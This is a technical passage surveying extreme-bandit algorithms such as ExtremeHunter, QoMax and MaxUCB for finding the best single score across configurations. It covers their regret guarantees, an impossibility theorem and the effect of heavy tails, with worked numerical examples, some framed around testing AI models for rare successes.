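A more ambitious approach is to predict each configuration's best score from the shape of its tail. This is how *ExtremeHunter* works, the algorithm that Carpentier and Valko introduced in *Extreme bandits*. It is designed for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of a score above $x$ is roughly $Cx^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large. Here $\alpha$ is the tail index, and $C$ sets the overall size of the probability. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the expected best score of $n$ runs is approximately

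$$(nC)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

We can estimate the tail index $\alpha$ by counting how many scores exceed each of two thresholds. Suppose that, out of 400 runs, 40 scored above 100 and 10 scored above 200. Doubling the threshold divided the count by four, or $2^2$, so $\alpha$ is about 2. ExtremeHunter makes the same comparison, but multiplies the threshold by $e$ (about 2.72) instead of 2. Since a tenth of the scores were above 100, $C$ is about 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. The forecast for the best of 1,000 runs is then about 1,770, nearly nine times the threshold of 200 that only 10 runs exceeded.

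Such a forecast is very sensitive to the tail index, so ExtremeHunter adds a margin of error to its estimates of $1/\alpha$ and $C$ and calculates the forecast from the higher values. In the example, raising $1/\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 with $C$ unchanged increases the forecast from 1,770 to about 8,800. The algorithm runs the configuration with the highest optimistic forecast, a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If that configuration is worse than its forecast suggested, the extra runs narrow its margin and lower its forecast until another configuration has the highest one.

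The user must supply the budget, a minimum number of runs for each configuration and a constant $b$, which describes how quickly each tail approaches an exact power law. It must be low enough to hold for every configuration. Carpentier and Valko cite an earlier proof that this rate cannot be determined from data, so the user has to assume a value for $b$.

The minimum number of runs can also be high. In a simulation by Achab and colleagues with three arms and a budget of 100,000 runs, the algorithm had to complete about 7,000 runs in total before it could make its first real choice. They found that when the budget is large enough, those initial runs nearly always identify the right arm. They therefore proposed *ExtremeETC* (*explore-then-commit*), which calculates the forecasts once, after the initial runs, and uses the rest of the budget on the arm with the best forecast. ExtremeETC has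 the same theoretical guarantees as ExtremeHunter, which updates its estimates after every run, but it avoids ExtremeHunter's computing time, which grows with the square of the budget.

### Comparing samples of equal size

If one configuration has had 40 runs and another has had five, comparing their best scores favors the first, because it had more chances at a high score. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) corrects for this with *Max-Median*, an algorithm that doesn't estimate the tail of the score distribution. In principle, it takes every possible set of five scores from the 40, finds the maximum of each set, and compares the median of those maxima with the best of the other configuration's five scores.

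There are 658,008 such sets, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. If configuration $k$ has had $N_k$ runs and the configuration with the fewest has had $m$, the algorithm takes the score ranked $N_k/m$ from the top, rounded up. In the example, it compares the eighth-highest of the 40 scores with the highest of the five. It usually runs the configuration for which this score is highest, but with a small probability it picks one at random. This probability shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the algorithm never permanently stops running any configuration.

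The early comparisons are therefore strict. While any configuration has had only one run, $m$ is 1 and the position equals the number of runs, so the algorithm compares configurations by their lowest scores. A single success can also lose its influence. If B has scored 90 once, it stays ahead of A while it has had no more runs than A. When B has had one more run than A, the algorithm uses B's second-highest score, 20, and switches to A. Once A has had as many runs as B, B leads again, so the two alternate until B has another success.

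In *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022) use samples of equal size from the start. Their *Quantile of Maxima* method, or QoMax, divides a configuration's runs into equal batches, takes the best score in each batch, and then takes a quantile of those best scores, usually the median. Suppose one configuration's batches have best scores of 40, 41, 42, 43 and 95, and another's have 52, 55, 57, 58 and 60. The medians are 42 and 57, so QoMax ranks the second configuration higher. The tester still keeps the 95, and uses the medians to help choose which configuration to run next.

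In the explore-then-commit version, QoMax-ETC, every configuration gets the same number of batches, and the one with the highest QoMax gets all the remaining runs. For a budget of $T$ runs, Baudry and colleagues recommend $(\log T)^2$ batches of $\log T$ runs, using natural logarithms. With a budget of 1,000, this is about 330 runs per configuration, so three configurations would use nearly all of it. With a budget of 10,000, it is about 780 runs per configuration, and ten configurations would use 78% of the budget. A tester with fewer runs available would need smaller or fewer batches.

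Small batches make it hard to notice rare successes. The median of B's batch maxima will usually be 90 only if more than half the batches contain a success, which takes at least 35 runs per batch. With a budget of 1,000, the recommended batch size is seven, so about 13% of batches would contain a success. Using a quantile of around 0.9 instead of the median could detect these successes, but it would also react more to luck. Baudry and colleagues consider the median appropriate in most cases, but describe one difficult setting in which a quantile close to 1 helps.

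QoMax-ETC needs a reasonable guess of the budget in advance, but a second version, QoMax-SDA, does not. In each round, QoMax-SDA picks the configuration with the most runs as the leader. It then compares each of the others with the leader in a "duel", using the challenger's whole history and part of the leader's. The algorithm runs the challengers that win, along with any that have had too few runs. If there are none, it runs the leader.

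### Adding a bonus to the best score

MaxUCB, from *Put CASH on Bandits*, is the simplest of these methods to carry out by hand. Its arms are types of machine-learning model, and each run tries new settings for one type. Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger first collected scores by trying 200 settings for each type, repeating this 32 times. The scores had an upper limit and clustered just below it, the opposite of a heavy tail.

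With scores like these, the best result gets close to the ceiling after relatively few runs, so there is less need to keep exploring. Before run number $t$, MaxUCB gives each configuration an index of

$$\text{best score so far} + \left(\frac{\alpha \log t}{n}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs that the configuration has had. The $\alpha$ here is a setting that controls exploration and has nothing to do with the tail index. Doubling $n$ cuts the bonus to a quarter. In a typical UCB algorithm for averages, the bonus shrinks with the square root of $n$, so doubling $n$ reduces it by only 29%.

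Suppose a tester has three configurations, C, D and E, with scores between 0 and 1, and sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. The algorithm first runs each once, and they score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The next six runs might go as follows.

| Run | Index of C | Index of D | Index of E | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.78 | C | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.15 | 0.95 | D | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.10 | E | 0.35 |
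| 7 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 | C | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 | D | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 | D | 0.58 |

All three have the same bonus before run 4, so the algorithm chooses C for its higher score. C's bonus then falls to a quarter of the others', so the algorithm runs D and E next. Before run 8, C's best score is 0.62 and D's is 0.55, but C has had three runs and D only two. Their bonuses are therefore 0.12 and 0.27, which puts D ahead, and D then produces the best score so far. D scores only 0.58 in run 9, which reduces its bonus but doesn't change its best score.

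If the best results for C, D and E stay at 0.62, 0.80 and 0.35, D keeps getting runs until C gets run 15 and E gets run 16. E's next runs are 57 and 215, so its poor start leaves it with only four of the first 100 runs.

This is reasonable if every configuration often scores near its own ceiling, since a few runs of E would then show most of what it can do. It works badly for configurations like B. If the tester divides the scores of A and B by 100 and keeps $\alpha$ at 0.5, B gets five of the first 100 runs unless it succeeds in one of them. B has about a 10% chance of doing so, compared with 87% if the tester runs B every time. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 gives B about 17 runs and a 29% chance of success. The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how rare the successes are, which the tester is trying to find out.

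### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much they have to remember and in how much the user has to know beforehand.

| Method | What it stores | What it assumes about the scores | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicirello and Smith's rule | A rating for each configuration | Gumbel distributions | Starting temperature and how fast it falls |
| Threshold Ascent | How often each configuration produced each score | Between 0 and 1, in fixed steps; one configuration increasingly ahead at high thresholds | $s$, $\delta$ and the budget |
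| Robust UCB with a threshold | All scores above the threshold, and the number of runs | Power-law tails | $u$, $\epsilon$ and $v$ |
| ExtremeHunter | All scores | Power-law tails with an index above 1 | $b$, the minimum number of runs and the budget |
| ExtremeETC | Scores from the initial runs | The same as ExtremeHunter | The same as ExtremeHunter |
| Max-Median | All scores, in order | No particular formula, but no ceiling | How fast random exploration declines |
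| QoMax-ETC | The best score in each batch | No ceiling; one configuration ahead at all high scores | The quantile, the number and size of batches, and the budget |
| MaxUCB | The number of runs and the best score of each configuration | A ceiling, with many scores close to it | $\alpha$ |

Most of these methods need the result of each run before choosing the next, which makes testing an AI model slow if a run takes several hours. The explore-then-commit methods make only one decision, so a tester can do all the exploratory runs in parallel, and then all the remaining runs in parallel.

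### Retry-based bandits

A newer method, *ReMax*, resembles an extreme bandit but has a different aim. Tong, Komiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits*, describe it as closely related to pass@k, because it chooses arms based on the best of several hypothetical attempts. Researchers originally developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

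ReMax keeps a *posterior* for each arm, which is a probability distribution over the arm's average reward, given the results so far. Before each run, it searches for the best set of probabilities with which to choose among the arms. It scores each set by the expected value of the highest average reward among $M$ hypothetical draws made with those probabilities, where the user chooses $M$. It then makes one real draw with the best set, runs that arm and updates the posterior.

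Suppose that $M$ is 2, one arm is known to average 50, and another is equally likely to average 30 or 60. If both imaginary draws go to the known arm, the result is 50. If both go to the uncertain arm, the expected result is only 45, because the arm has the same average both times. If the draws go to different arms, the expected value of the higher average is 55, because there is a 50% chance that the uncertain arm averages 60, and otherwise the known arm's 50 is higher. The best compromise is to run the uncertain arm a third of the time.

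This calculation takes the maximum over the arms' *averages*, so it rewards uncertainty about which arm is best on average. Once the tester knows the averages, the variation between runs of the same arm, which makes B attractive, has no effect. ReMax would therefore end up running A almost every time.

Tong and colleagues measure ordinary regret. They prove that it grows more slowly than the number of runs when rewards follow a bell curve, but this result does not bound extreme regret. ReMax could help a tester find a configuration with a high success rate, because the average of a pass-or-fail score is the success rate.

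## What can these methods guarantee, and why do they need assumptions?

The guarantees for extreme bandits compare a method with the single-arm oracle, the imaginary searcher who spends every run on the best configuration for the budget. Most of them describe what happens as the budget grows without limit. Let $M^*(n)$ be the oracle's best score from $n$ runs and $M(n)$ the method's. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two senses in which the regret can vanish. In the *weak sense*, the ratio of the expected best scores approaches 1:

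$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M(n)]}{\mathbb{E}[M^*(n)]} \to 1.$$

In the *strong sense*, the difference between them approaches zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[M^*(n)] - \mathbb{E}[M(n)] \to 0.$$

Suppose that after $n$ runs the oracle's expected best score is $\sqrt{n}$ and the method's is $\sqrt{n} - n^{1/4}$. With 10,000 runs, they score 100 and 90. With 100 million runs, they score 10,000 and 9,900. The method's score rises from 90% of the oracle's to 99% and approaches 100% as $n$ grows, so its regret vanishes in the weak sense, even though the gap between them grows from 10 points to 100.

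Baudry and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that ExtremeHunter's regret vanishes in the weak sense when the tails are close to power laws, and that Max-Median's vanishes in the strong sense when the tails are exponential. Threshold Ascent was proposed without such a proof.

### Scores with a ceiling

Both definitions are useful only if scores can grow without limit. Nishihara and colleagues point out that when scores have a ceiling, the regret vanishes for any method that keeps returning to every configuration. Given enough runs, both the method and the oracle will get arbitrarily close to the highest score available.

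The opening example shows how little this requires. Configuration A always scores 50, and configuration B scores 90 in 2% of runs and 20 in the rest. Suppose a tester runs B once in every 100 runs and A in the other 99.

| Budget | Oracle's expected best | Tester's expected best | Extreme regret | Runs the tester needs to match the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 29.9 | 7,300 |
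| 1,000 | 90.0 | 57.3 | 32.7 | 97,300 |
| 10,000 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 997,300 |
| 100,000 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 9,997,300 |

The tester wastes 99% of the budget, yet the regret still vanishes under both definitions. These definitions rule out almost no mistakes except permanently abandoning a good configuration.

Measuring losses instead of scores creates the opposite problem. Suppose one configuration fails in 10% of runs and another always fails, and the loss is 1 if every run fails and 0 otherwise. A strategy that wastes only its first run on the bad configuration has ten times the oracle's expected loss at every budget, because the oracle has one more chance to succeed.

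Nishihara and colleagues therefore count runs, as in the last column of the table. They define regret as the number of runs that the method needs to match the oracle, divided by the number that the oracle had:

$$R(n) = \frac{1}{n}\min\big\{n' : \mathbb{E}[M(n')] \ge \mathbb{E}[M^*(n)]\big\}.$$

A method has "no extreme regret" if this ratio approaches 1 or less as the budget grows, whatever the configurations are. For the tester in the table, the ratio approaches 100. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the score, and it works equally well whether the goal is to maximize or minimize. But it can magnify trivial differences. With 1,000 runs, the oracle's expected score is within a millionth of a point of 90, and the tester needs 97,300 runs only because the definition requires matching that score exactly.

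### The impossibility theorem

With this definition, Nishihara and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee no extreme regret. For any method, there is a set of $K$ configurations for which

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} R(n) \ge K.$$

This means there are arbitrarily large budgets at which the method needs about $K$ times as many runs as the oracle. An equal split never needs more than $K$ times as many, because after $Kn$ runs it has run every configuration $n$ times, including the one the oracle would have chosen. Its expected best score is therefore at least as high as the oracle's from $n$ runs. To improve on the equal split's guarantee, a method has to assume something about the scores.

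The proof uses configurations that nearly always give the worst possible result but occasionally produce a prize. Each prize is assigned to one configuration, picked at random and independently of the other prizes. Nishihara and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1, which we subtract from 1 to get scores. With two configurations, the first prize is a score of 0.9375, and the configuration that holds it has a one in 16 chance of producing it on each run. The second prize is 0.99998, with a chance of one in 65,536, and the third has a chance of about one in 2 × 10⁴³.

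The best configuration keeps changing with the budget. For 45 runs, it is the one that holds the first prize, and for about 727,000 runs, it is the one that holds the second, which may be the other configuration. The tester can't infer where the second prize is from the first prize or from the thousands of zeros. The tester learns which configuration holds a prize only by winning it, when the information is no longer needed. Until then, no method does better on average than spreading its runs evenly. For each prize, the random placement slows the method down by a factor of about $K$ with probability at least $1/K$. At least one fixed placement therefore does so for infinitely many prizes.

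No one will ever run a test long enough to reach the third prize, but a single prize is enough to cause problems at ordinary budgets. Suppose only one of 20 configurations ever produces a high score, in 1% of its runs, and the other results look the same for all 20. Whichever method a tester uses, they need on average 20 times as many runs as the oracle for the same chance of seeing that score. This problem is especially likely in tests where each run can only pass or fail.

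Nishihara and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't rule out better performance in practice, because it concerns the worst case. Configurations on which one method fails may be easy for another. In their field, choosing settings for machine learning, many settings have a "sweet spot" outside which performance is poor, and a good method could exploit this.

### Three oracles

The theorem uses the single-arm oracle, but Nishihara and colleagues describe two others. The *optimal oracle* knows every distribution and the budget, and can switch between configurations in response to the scores. The *greedy oracle* also knows the distributions but doesn't need to know the budget, because it picks whichever configuration offers the largest expected improvement from the next run alone.

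A budget of two runs is enough to separate them. The example, translated from costs to scores, has a safe configuration that always scores 0.5 and a risky one that scores 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Safe twice | 0.5 |
| Risky twice | 0.4375 |
| One of each | 0.625 |

The single-arm oracle runs the safe configuration twice and gets 0.5. The greedy oracle runs the safe one first, because its average is higher, and then the risky one, because a second safe run can't improve on the first. This gives 0.625, the same as the optimal oracle.

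All three oracles are equivalent if one configuration is at least as likely as every other to reach any given score. Otherwise, the optimal oracle can beat the single-arm oracle. Using the single-arm oracle makes the impossibility theorem stronger, because a method that can't match it can't match the optimal oracle either.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Baudry and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming that one configuration has a *dominant* tail. This means that there is a constant $C$ greater than 1 such that, for every score $y$ above some level,

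$$P(\text{dominant configuration scores above } y) > C \times P(\text{any other scores above } y).$$

If $C$ is 1.1, for example, the dominant configuration is over 10% more likely than any other to beat each sufficiently high score, so the lead can't keep switching between configurations as it does in the theorem's proof. Baudry and colleagues believe this is the weakest assumption anyone has made for extreme bandits. They prove that QoMax-ETC's regret vanishes in the strong sense under this assumption and a mild condition on how fast the dominant configuration's maximum grows.

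They do this by splitting the regret into two parts. The first is the loss from exploring, which fades because the exploratory runs become a tiny share of the budget, so losing them barely lowers the expected maximum. The second is the probability of committing to the wrong configuration, multiplied by the oracle's expected best score. This probability falls exponentially with the number of batches, so it shrinks faster than the expected best score grows. This requires large enough batches, and the size needed depends on the distributions. For two power laws with tail indices of 1.5 and 2, three runs per batch is enough.

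A more demanding assumption is that the scores follow a known formula. Under assumptions of this kind, Streeter and Smith (2006), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem*, prove that the gap to the single best arm approaches zero. To find, with probability $1-\delta$, an arm whose expected maximum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, they need a number of trials of order

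$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\right)(\ln n)^2.$$

Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of trials needed, while a larger budget $n$ has only a small effect. A formula helps because it links common scores to rare ones, so every run provides information about the tail. In the impossibility proof, common scores provide almost no information about the tail.

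Carpentier and Valko think real scores are unlikely to follow such a formula exactly, so ExtremeHunter assumes only an approximate power law. Nishihara and colleagues think the formulas may be realistic if each score is the maximum of many independent results. A run in which the model makes many separate attempts and keeps the best would come closest to this.

The third approach is meant for scores with a ceiling. *Put CASH on Bandits*, which introduced MaxUCB, describes how many scores fall near the top. If $b$ is the highest score a configuration can reach, its distribution satisfies

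$$L\varepsilon \le P(\text{score} \ge b - \varepsilon) \le U\varepsilon$$

for some constants $L$ and $U$. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $L$ of 1 means that at least 1% of runs come within 0.01 of the configuration's own ceiling. In the paper's machine-learning data, $L$ was mostly above 1 and $U$ mostly below 10. Balef and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to such data, because its counterexamples have "absurd values for L". For configuration B, with its scores divided by 100, $L$ is about 0.03.

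MaxUCB's guarantee also requires a gap between the expected best scores of the top configuration and the rest. If the tester knows $L$, the smallest gap and the budget, the regret shrinks at a rate of order $K \log n/\sqrt{n}$. Balef and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners don't know these quantities. The guarantee is loose for small budgets. With 1,000 runs, an $L$ of 1, a $U$ of 5, a gap of 0.04 and the recommended exploration setting, the upper limit on runs of an inferior configuration is about 800. MaxUCB's good results on benchmarks are better evidence for using it than this bound.

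*Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar rule for finding formulas that fit data. It assumes that the probability of a score above $x$ is $(1 - x/b)^a$, where a larger $a$ makes scores near the ceiling $b$ rarer. After 10,000 runs of the best configuration alone, the expected best score is about 0.01% below the ceiling if $a$ is 1 and about 9% below it if $a$ is 4. No allocation method can remove this shortfall, and it shrinks more slowly than the regret, so for large budgets the rarity of good scores matters more than the choice of method.

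The user also needs a setting that matches $a$, which Huang and colleagues say is generally unknown, though it can sometimes be estimated. For two configurations whose ceilings differ by 0.1, the settings they suggest give a guarantee that begins at about 3,200 runs if $a$ is 2, but at about 680,000 if $a$ is 4. They also consider scores that become exponentially rare near the ceiling. The shortfall can then shrink as slowly as $1/\ln n$, so halving it requires squaring the number of runs, for example from 1,000 to a million.

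David and Shimkin (2016), in *PAC Lower Bounds and Efficient Algorithms for The Max K-Armed Bandit Problem*, assume that the user knows in advance a minimum probability that a run comes within $\varepsilon$ of its configuration's ceiling. Their algorithm then finds a score within $\varepsilon$ of the highest ceiling with a chosen probability, and they prove that, under some further conditions, no algorithm can use substantially fewer runs. Suppose that at least 1% of each configuration's runs fall within one point of its ceiling, 2% within two points, and so on. Ruling out a configuration whose ceiling is 20 points below the highest then takes roughly a twentieth as many runs as ruling out one whose ceiling is one point below. Adaptive allocation can use this difference to save runs compared with an equal split.

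### What a tester could check beforehand

A tester can't verify that a configuration has a dominant tail, because the assumption covers all scores above some level, including scores nobody has observed. A configuration that leads at every observed score could still fall behind at higher ones. Taken literally, the assumption also fails for any test with a maximum score, because every configuration has zero probability of exceeding that maximum, so none leads there.

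A tester can reject a formula for the tail if it fits the scores collected so far poorly, as Streeter and Smith found was often the case for their scheduling rules. But a good fit to a few hundred scores doesn't show that the formula holds for scores higher than those observed.

The assumption about scores near a ceiling is the most practical of the three. The scoring scale usually gives the highest possible score, and a tester can check results from an earlier model to see whether each configuration's scores cluster near its best. But the constant $L$ refers to what the configuration can reach, which may be far above what it has reached so far. If 150 runs all score between 40 and 50, there is still an 86% chance that they missed an ability that appears in one run in 1,000. David and Shimkin's version at least requires the tester to state how rare a success the search should find. The tester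 can choose that figure according to the threat, even if they cannot verify that every configuration meets it.

### Learning from earlier attempts

A related paper, *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026), studies an agent that makes $k$ attempts at a task, each consisting of many steps. The agent is evaluated by *max@k*, the expected value of the highest total reward among the $k$ attempts. The paper examines how much the agent gains if its choices can depend on how earlier attempts went.

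Their first example resembles the two-run example above, except that the safe choice occasionally fails. Suppose the safe choice yields 0.5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, while the risky choice yields 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The best fixed plan for two attempts is to make each choice once, which gives an expected best result of 0.5875. An agent that can react to the first result can raise this to 0.6075 by starting with the safe choice, then switching to the risky one if it succeeds or repeating the safe one if it fails.

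The advantage can be larger with more attempts. In another example with $k$ attempts, the safe choice yields $1/k$ with probability $1/k$, and the risky one yields 0.5 with probability $1/k^2$. The adaptive agent plays safe until its first success and then always takes the risky choice, since another safe success would add nothing. With $k = 100$, its expected best is about 0.0081, compared with 0.0065 for the best fixed plan. As $k$ grows, the advantage approaches a factor of at least 1.24. The agent in these examples already knows all the probabilities, so the gain comes only from reacting to outcomes. A tester who allocates all attempts in advance gives up this gain as well as the chance to learn which configurations are good.

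Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent can choose optimally without remembering everything if it knows its current situation, the best total from earlier attempts and the total so far in the current one.

If the agent doesn't know the probabilities, learning a nearly optimal strategy can take on the order of $k$ times more samples than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because repeated attempts magnify small differences. If one action succeeds 1% of the time and another 1.1%, the difference hardly matters for a single attempt, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is 63% for the first and 67% for the second. Telling the two actions apart with 95% reliability takes about 56,000 trials of each.

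This factor of $k$ is a worst case. Poiani and colleagues show that when the required accuracy is high enough, sampling every action equally often in every situation achieves the same rate in problems whose rules don't change from step to step. Adaptive sampling therefore can't improve the worst-case rate by more than minor factors. Their result applies to an agent that learns first and is then judged on $k$ new attempts, whereas in an extreme bandit the exploratory runs count towards the maximum.

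## How do heavy tails change the guarantees?

When an extreme bandit runs the wrong configuration, how much it loses depends on how fast the best score grows with the number of runs. The best score grows much faster with heavy tails than with light ones.

### How fast the best score grows

If a fraction $Cx^{-\alpha}$ of a configuration's runs score above $x$ when $x$ is large, then $n$ runs produce $nCx^{-\alpha}$ such scores on average. This average equals 1 when $x = (nC)^{1/\alpha}$, so the best score is usually roughly that size.

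For the expected value, start with the probability that all $n$ runs score $x$ or less. This is $(1 - Cx^{-\alpha})^n$, which is close to $e^{-nCx^{-\alpha}}$ for large $n$. Adding up the probability of exceeding $x$ over all positive values of $x$ gives the expected best score:

$$\mathbb{E}[M(n)] \approx \int_0^\infty \left(1 - e^{-nCx^{-\alpha}}\right)dx = (nC)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

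ExtremeHunter uses this formula for its forecasts. With $C = 1$ and 1,000 runs, it gives an expected maximum of about 268 for a tail index of 1.5 and 56 for an index of 2.

If a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the runs score above $x$, the scores have an exponential tail and are distributed like the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random and never age. If $n$ bulbs have an average life of one year, the first fails after $1/n$ years on average, the next after another $1/(n-1)$ years, and so on. The last bulb fails after an average of $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/n$ years, or about $\ln n + 0.58$. For 1,000 bulbs, this is only 7.5 years.

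If $n$ scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they divide that range into $n + 1$ gaps of equal average length. The highest score therefore averages $1 - 1/(n+1)$.

| Tail | Expected best of 500 runs | Expected best of 1,000 runs | Loss from wasting half of 1,000 runs | Runs needed to double the expected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, index 1.5 | 169 | 268 | 37% | 2,800 |
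| Power law, index 2 | 40 | 56 | 29% | 4,000 |
| Exponential | 6.79 | 7.49 | 9% | 1.8 million |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.1% | Impossible |

The losses differ because the gap between the best and second-best scores depends on the tail. A tester who wastes half of the 1,000 runs has a 50% chance of missing the best score. With an index of 1.5, the average second-best score is a third of the average best score, so missing the best is a serious loss. With an exponential tail, the second-best score is lower by 1 on average, and with uniform scores it is lower by about 0.001.

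When the tail is heavy, the expected value can also overstate what a typical search finds. With a tail index of 1.5, the best of 1,000 runs has a median of about 128, less than half its expected value of 268, because a few extremely lucky searches pull the average up.

### The cost of choosing the wrong configuration

Giving every run to the wrong configuration lowers the expected best score even more. If a tester uses all 1,000 runs on the configuration with an index of 2 when one with an index of 1.5 was available, the expected best score is 56 instead of 268, a loss of 79%. With a million runs, the loss is 93%.

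Bhatt and colleagues show that this growing loss is specific to power laws. The ratio between the expected maxima of two power-law arms with different indices goes to infinity as the budget grows. For exponential tails, where a fraction of about $e^{-\lambda x}$ of the scores exceed $x$, the ratio approaches a constant. If one arm has a $\lambda$ of 1.5 and another a $\lambda$ of 2, choosing the second lowers the expected maximum by about 25%, however large the budget is.

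A simulation by Achab and colleagues has three arms with tail indices of 15, 1.5 and 10. The arm with an index of 1.5 has the lowest average score, 3.0, compared with 3.7 and 3.5 for the others. But its expected best of 100,000 runs is about 5,800, while theirs are 7.7 and 11. It leads even with two runs, where its expected best is 4.5 and the others' are below 4.

The configuration with the heaviest tail can take far longer to come out ahead if few of its runs reach that tail. Suppose one configuration scores zero in 90% of its runs and its other scores follow a power law with index 1.5, while all of a second configuration's scores follow a power law with index 2. The formula puts the first configuration ahead after about 840 runs. If it scores zero in 99% of its runs, it needs about 8.4 million. A smaller tail index is therefore a reason to prefer a configuration only if the budget is large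 enough for the tail to matter.

### When a heavy tail is easy to recognise

When one configuration has a much heavier tail than the others, choosing the wrong one loses more, but the right one can be easier to find because it soon produces scores that the others almost never reach. Carpentier and Valko tested this with three arms whose scores followed exact power laws with indices of 5, 1.1 and 2. ExtremeHunter eventually gave most of its runs to the arm with an index of 1.1, which had the heaviest tail. An ordinary UCB algorithm, which looks for the highest average, found that arm even sooner because the arm's average was also the highest.

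In the second simulation, the arm with the heaviest tail, which had an index of 1.1, returned zero in 80% of its runs, and this lowered its average to 2.2. An arm with an index of 1.5 averaged 3.0, so UCB eventually concentrated on that arm and did worse than both ExtremeHunter and Threshold Ascent. At the simulation's budget of 10,000 runs, the growth formula gives an expected best of about 10,500 for the arm with an index of 1.1 and 1,200 for the arm with an index of 1.5.

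The best configuration is easier to identify when the tails differ greatly. If every configuration has a tail index close to 1.1, the stakes are high, but it is still hard to identify the best one.

### What ExtremeHunter guarantees

ExtremeHunter's guarantee lets scores depart from an exact power law within a limit, the *second-order Pareto condition*:

$$\left|P(\text{score} > x) - Cx^{-\alpha}\right| \le C'x^{-\alpha(1+\beta)}.$$

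The right side is the largest permitted error. It shrinks faster than the power law, and $\beta$ determines how much faster. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and both constants are 1. At a score of 10, the true probability can differ from the power law by 1% if $\beta$ is 1, but by 63% if $\beta$ is 0.1. Even at a score of 1,000, a $\beta$ of 0.1 permits an error of 25%. A tester may then learn little about much higher scores from the ones already seen.

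Some condition of this kind is necessary. Carpentier and Valko note that if the scores only have to approach a power law eventually, there is no guaranteed rate at which the maximum approaches its predicted behaviour.

The constant $b$ that the user supplies in advance must be no larger than any configuration's $\beta$. A cautious user would choose a small $b$, but this is expensive. Apart from logarithmic factors, ExtremeHunter's margin of error for $1/\alpha$ after $T$ runs of a configuration is proportional to

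$$T^{-b/(2b+1)}.$$

Halving the margin takes eight times as many runs if $b$ is 1, and 4,096 times as many if $b$ is 0.1. If the user sets $b$ too high, the guarantee no longer applies and the margins may be too narrow. Carpentier and Valko set $b$ to 1 in their experiments.

For large budgets, they prove that the regret is at most a certain share of the oracle's expected best score. If $\alpha^*$ is the tail index of the best configuration, this share is of order

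$$n^{-b/((b+1)\alpha^*)}.$$

When $b$ is 1 and $\alpha^*$ is 1.5, a budget 1,000 times larger reduces the share by a factor of 10. When $\alpha^*$ is 3, the factor is only about 3. Carpentier and Valko attribute the better rate to very heavy tails being "much easier to recognize".

This bound shows only that the regret vanishes in the weak sense, as a share of the oracle's expected best score. With an $\alpha^*$ of 1.5, multiplying the budget by 1,000 multiplies that score by 100, so if the regret's share falls to a tenth of what it was, the regret in points still grows tenfold.

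### A tighter bound

Achab and colleagues found that the growth in points came from a loose step in the proof, which allowed too much for the possibility that all the scores are low. For a heavy-tailed configuration with many runs, this possibility is extremely remote. Once they accounted for this, the bound on the regret became

$$O\!\left((\ln n)^{2(2b+1)/b}\; n^{-(1-1/\alpha^*)} + n^{-(b-1/\alpha^*)}\right).$$

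The left-hand term comes mainly from exploring the other configurations, and the right-hand term comes from departures from an exact power law. If $b$ is greater than $1/\alpha^*$, both terms vanish, so the regret vanishes in the strong sense. For a tail index of 1.5, $b$ has to be above 2/3. A $b$ of 1 is always enough, because the theorem requires $\alpha^*$ to be greater than 1.

In their three-arm simulation, the regret of ExtremeETC fell roughly as $n^{-0.333}$ late in the search, almost exactly matching the predicted exponent of $-1/3$. They also prove that the bound is tight for ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC when $b$ is at least 1 and the best tail is much heavier than the next one. If $\alpha^*$ is 1.5, the next-heaviest tail must have an index above 9. The other two arms in the simulation, with indices of 10 and 15, meet this requirement, but many practical problems would not.

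The tighter bound also shows a disadvantage of heavy tails. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the exploration term takes eight times the budget when $\alpha^*$ is 1.5 and 2,048 times the budget when it is 1.1. Each exploratory run loses more points when the tail is heavier, even if the best configuration is easier to find.

Both bounds are hard to apply to a particular budget because they contain constants that depend on the unknown tails. With a $b$ of 1, for example, the theory requires a number of initial runs per configuration proportional to $(\ln n)^6$, but a tester can't calculate the multiplier without knowing the tails. For a budget of 100,000, $(\ln n)^6$ is 2.3 million, so a multiplier of 1 would require more than the whole budget. The simulation needed only about 2,300 initial runs per arm, which implies a multiplier of about 0.001.

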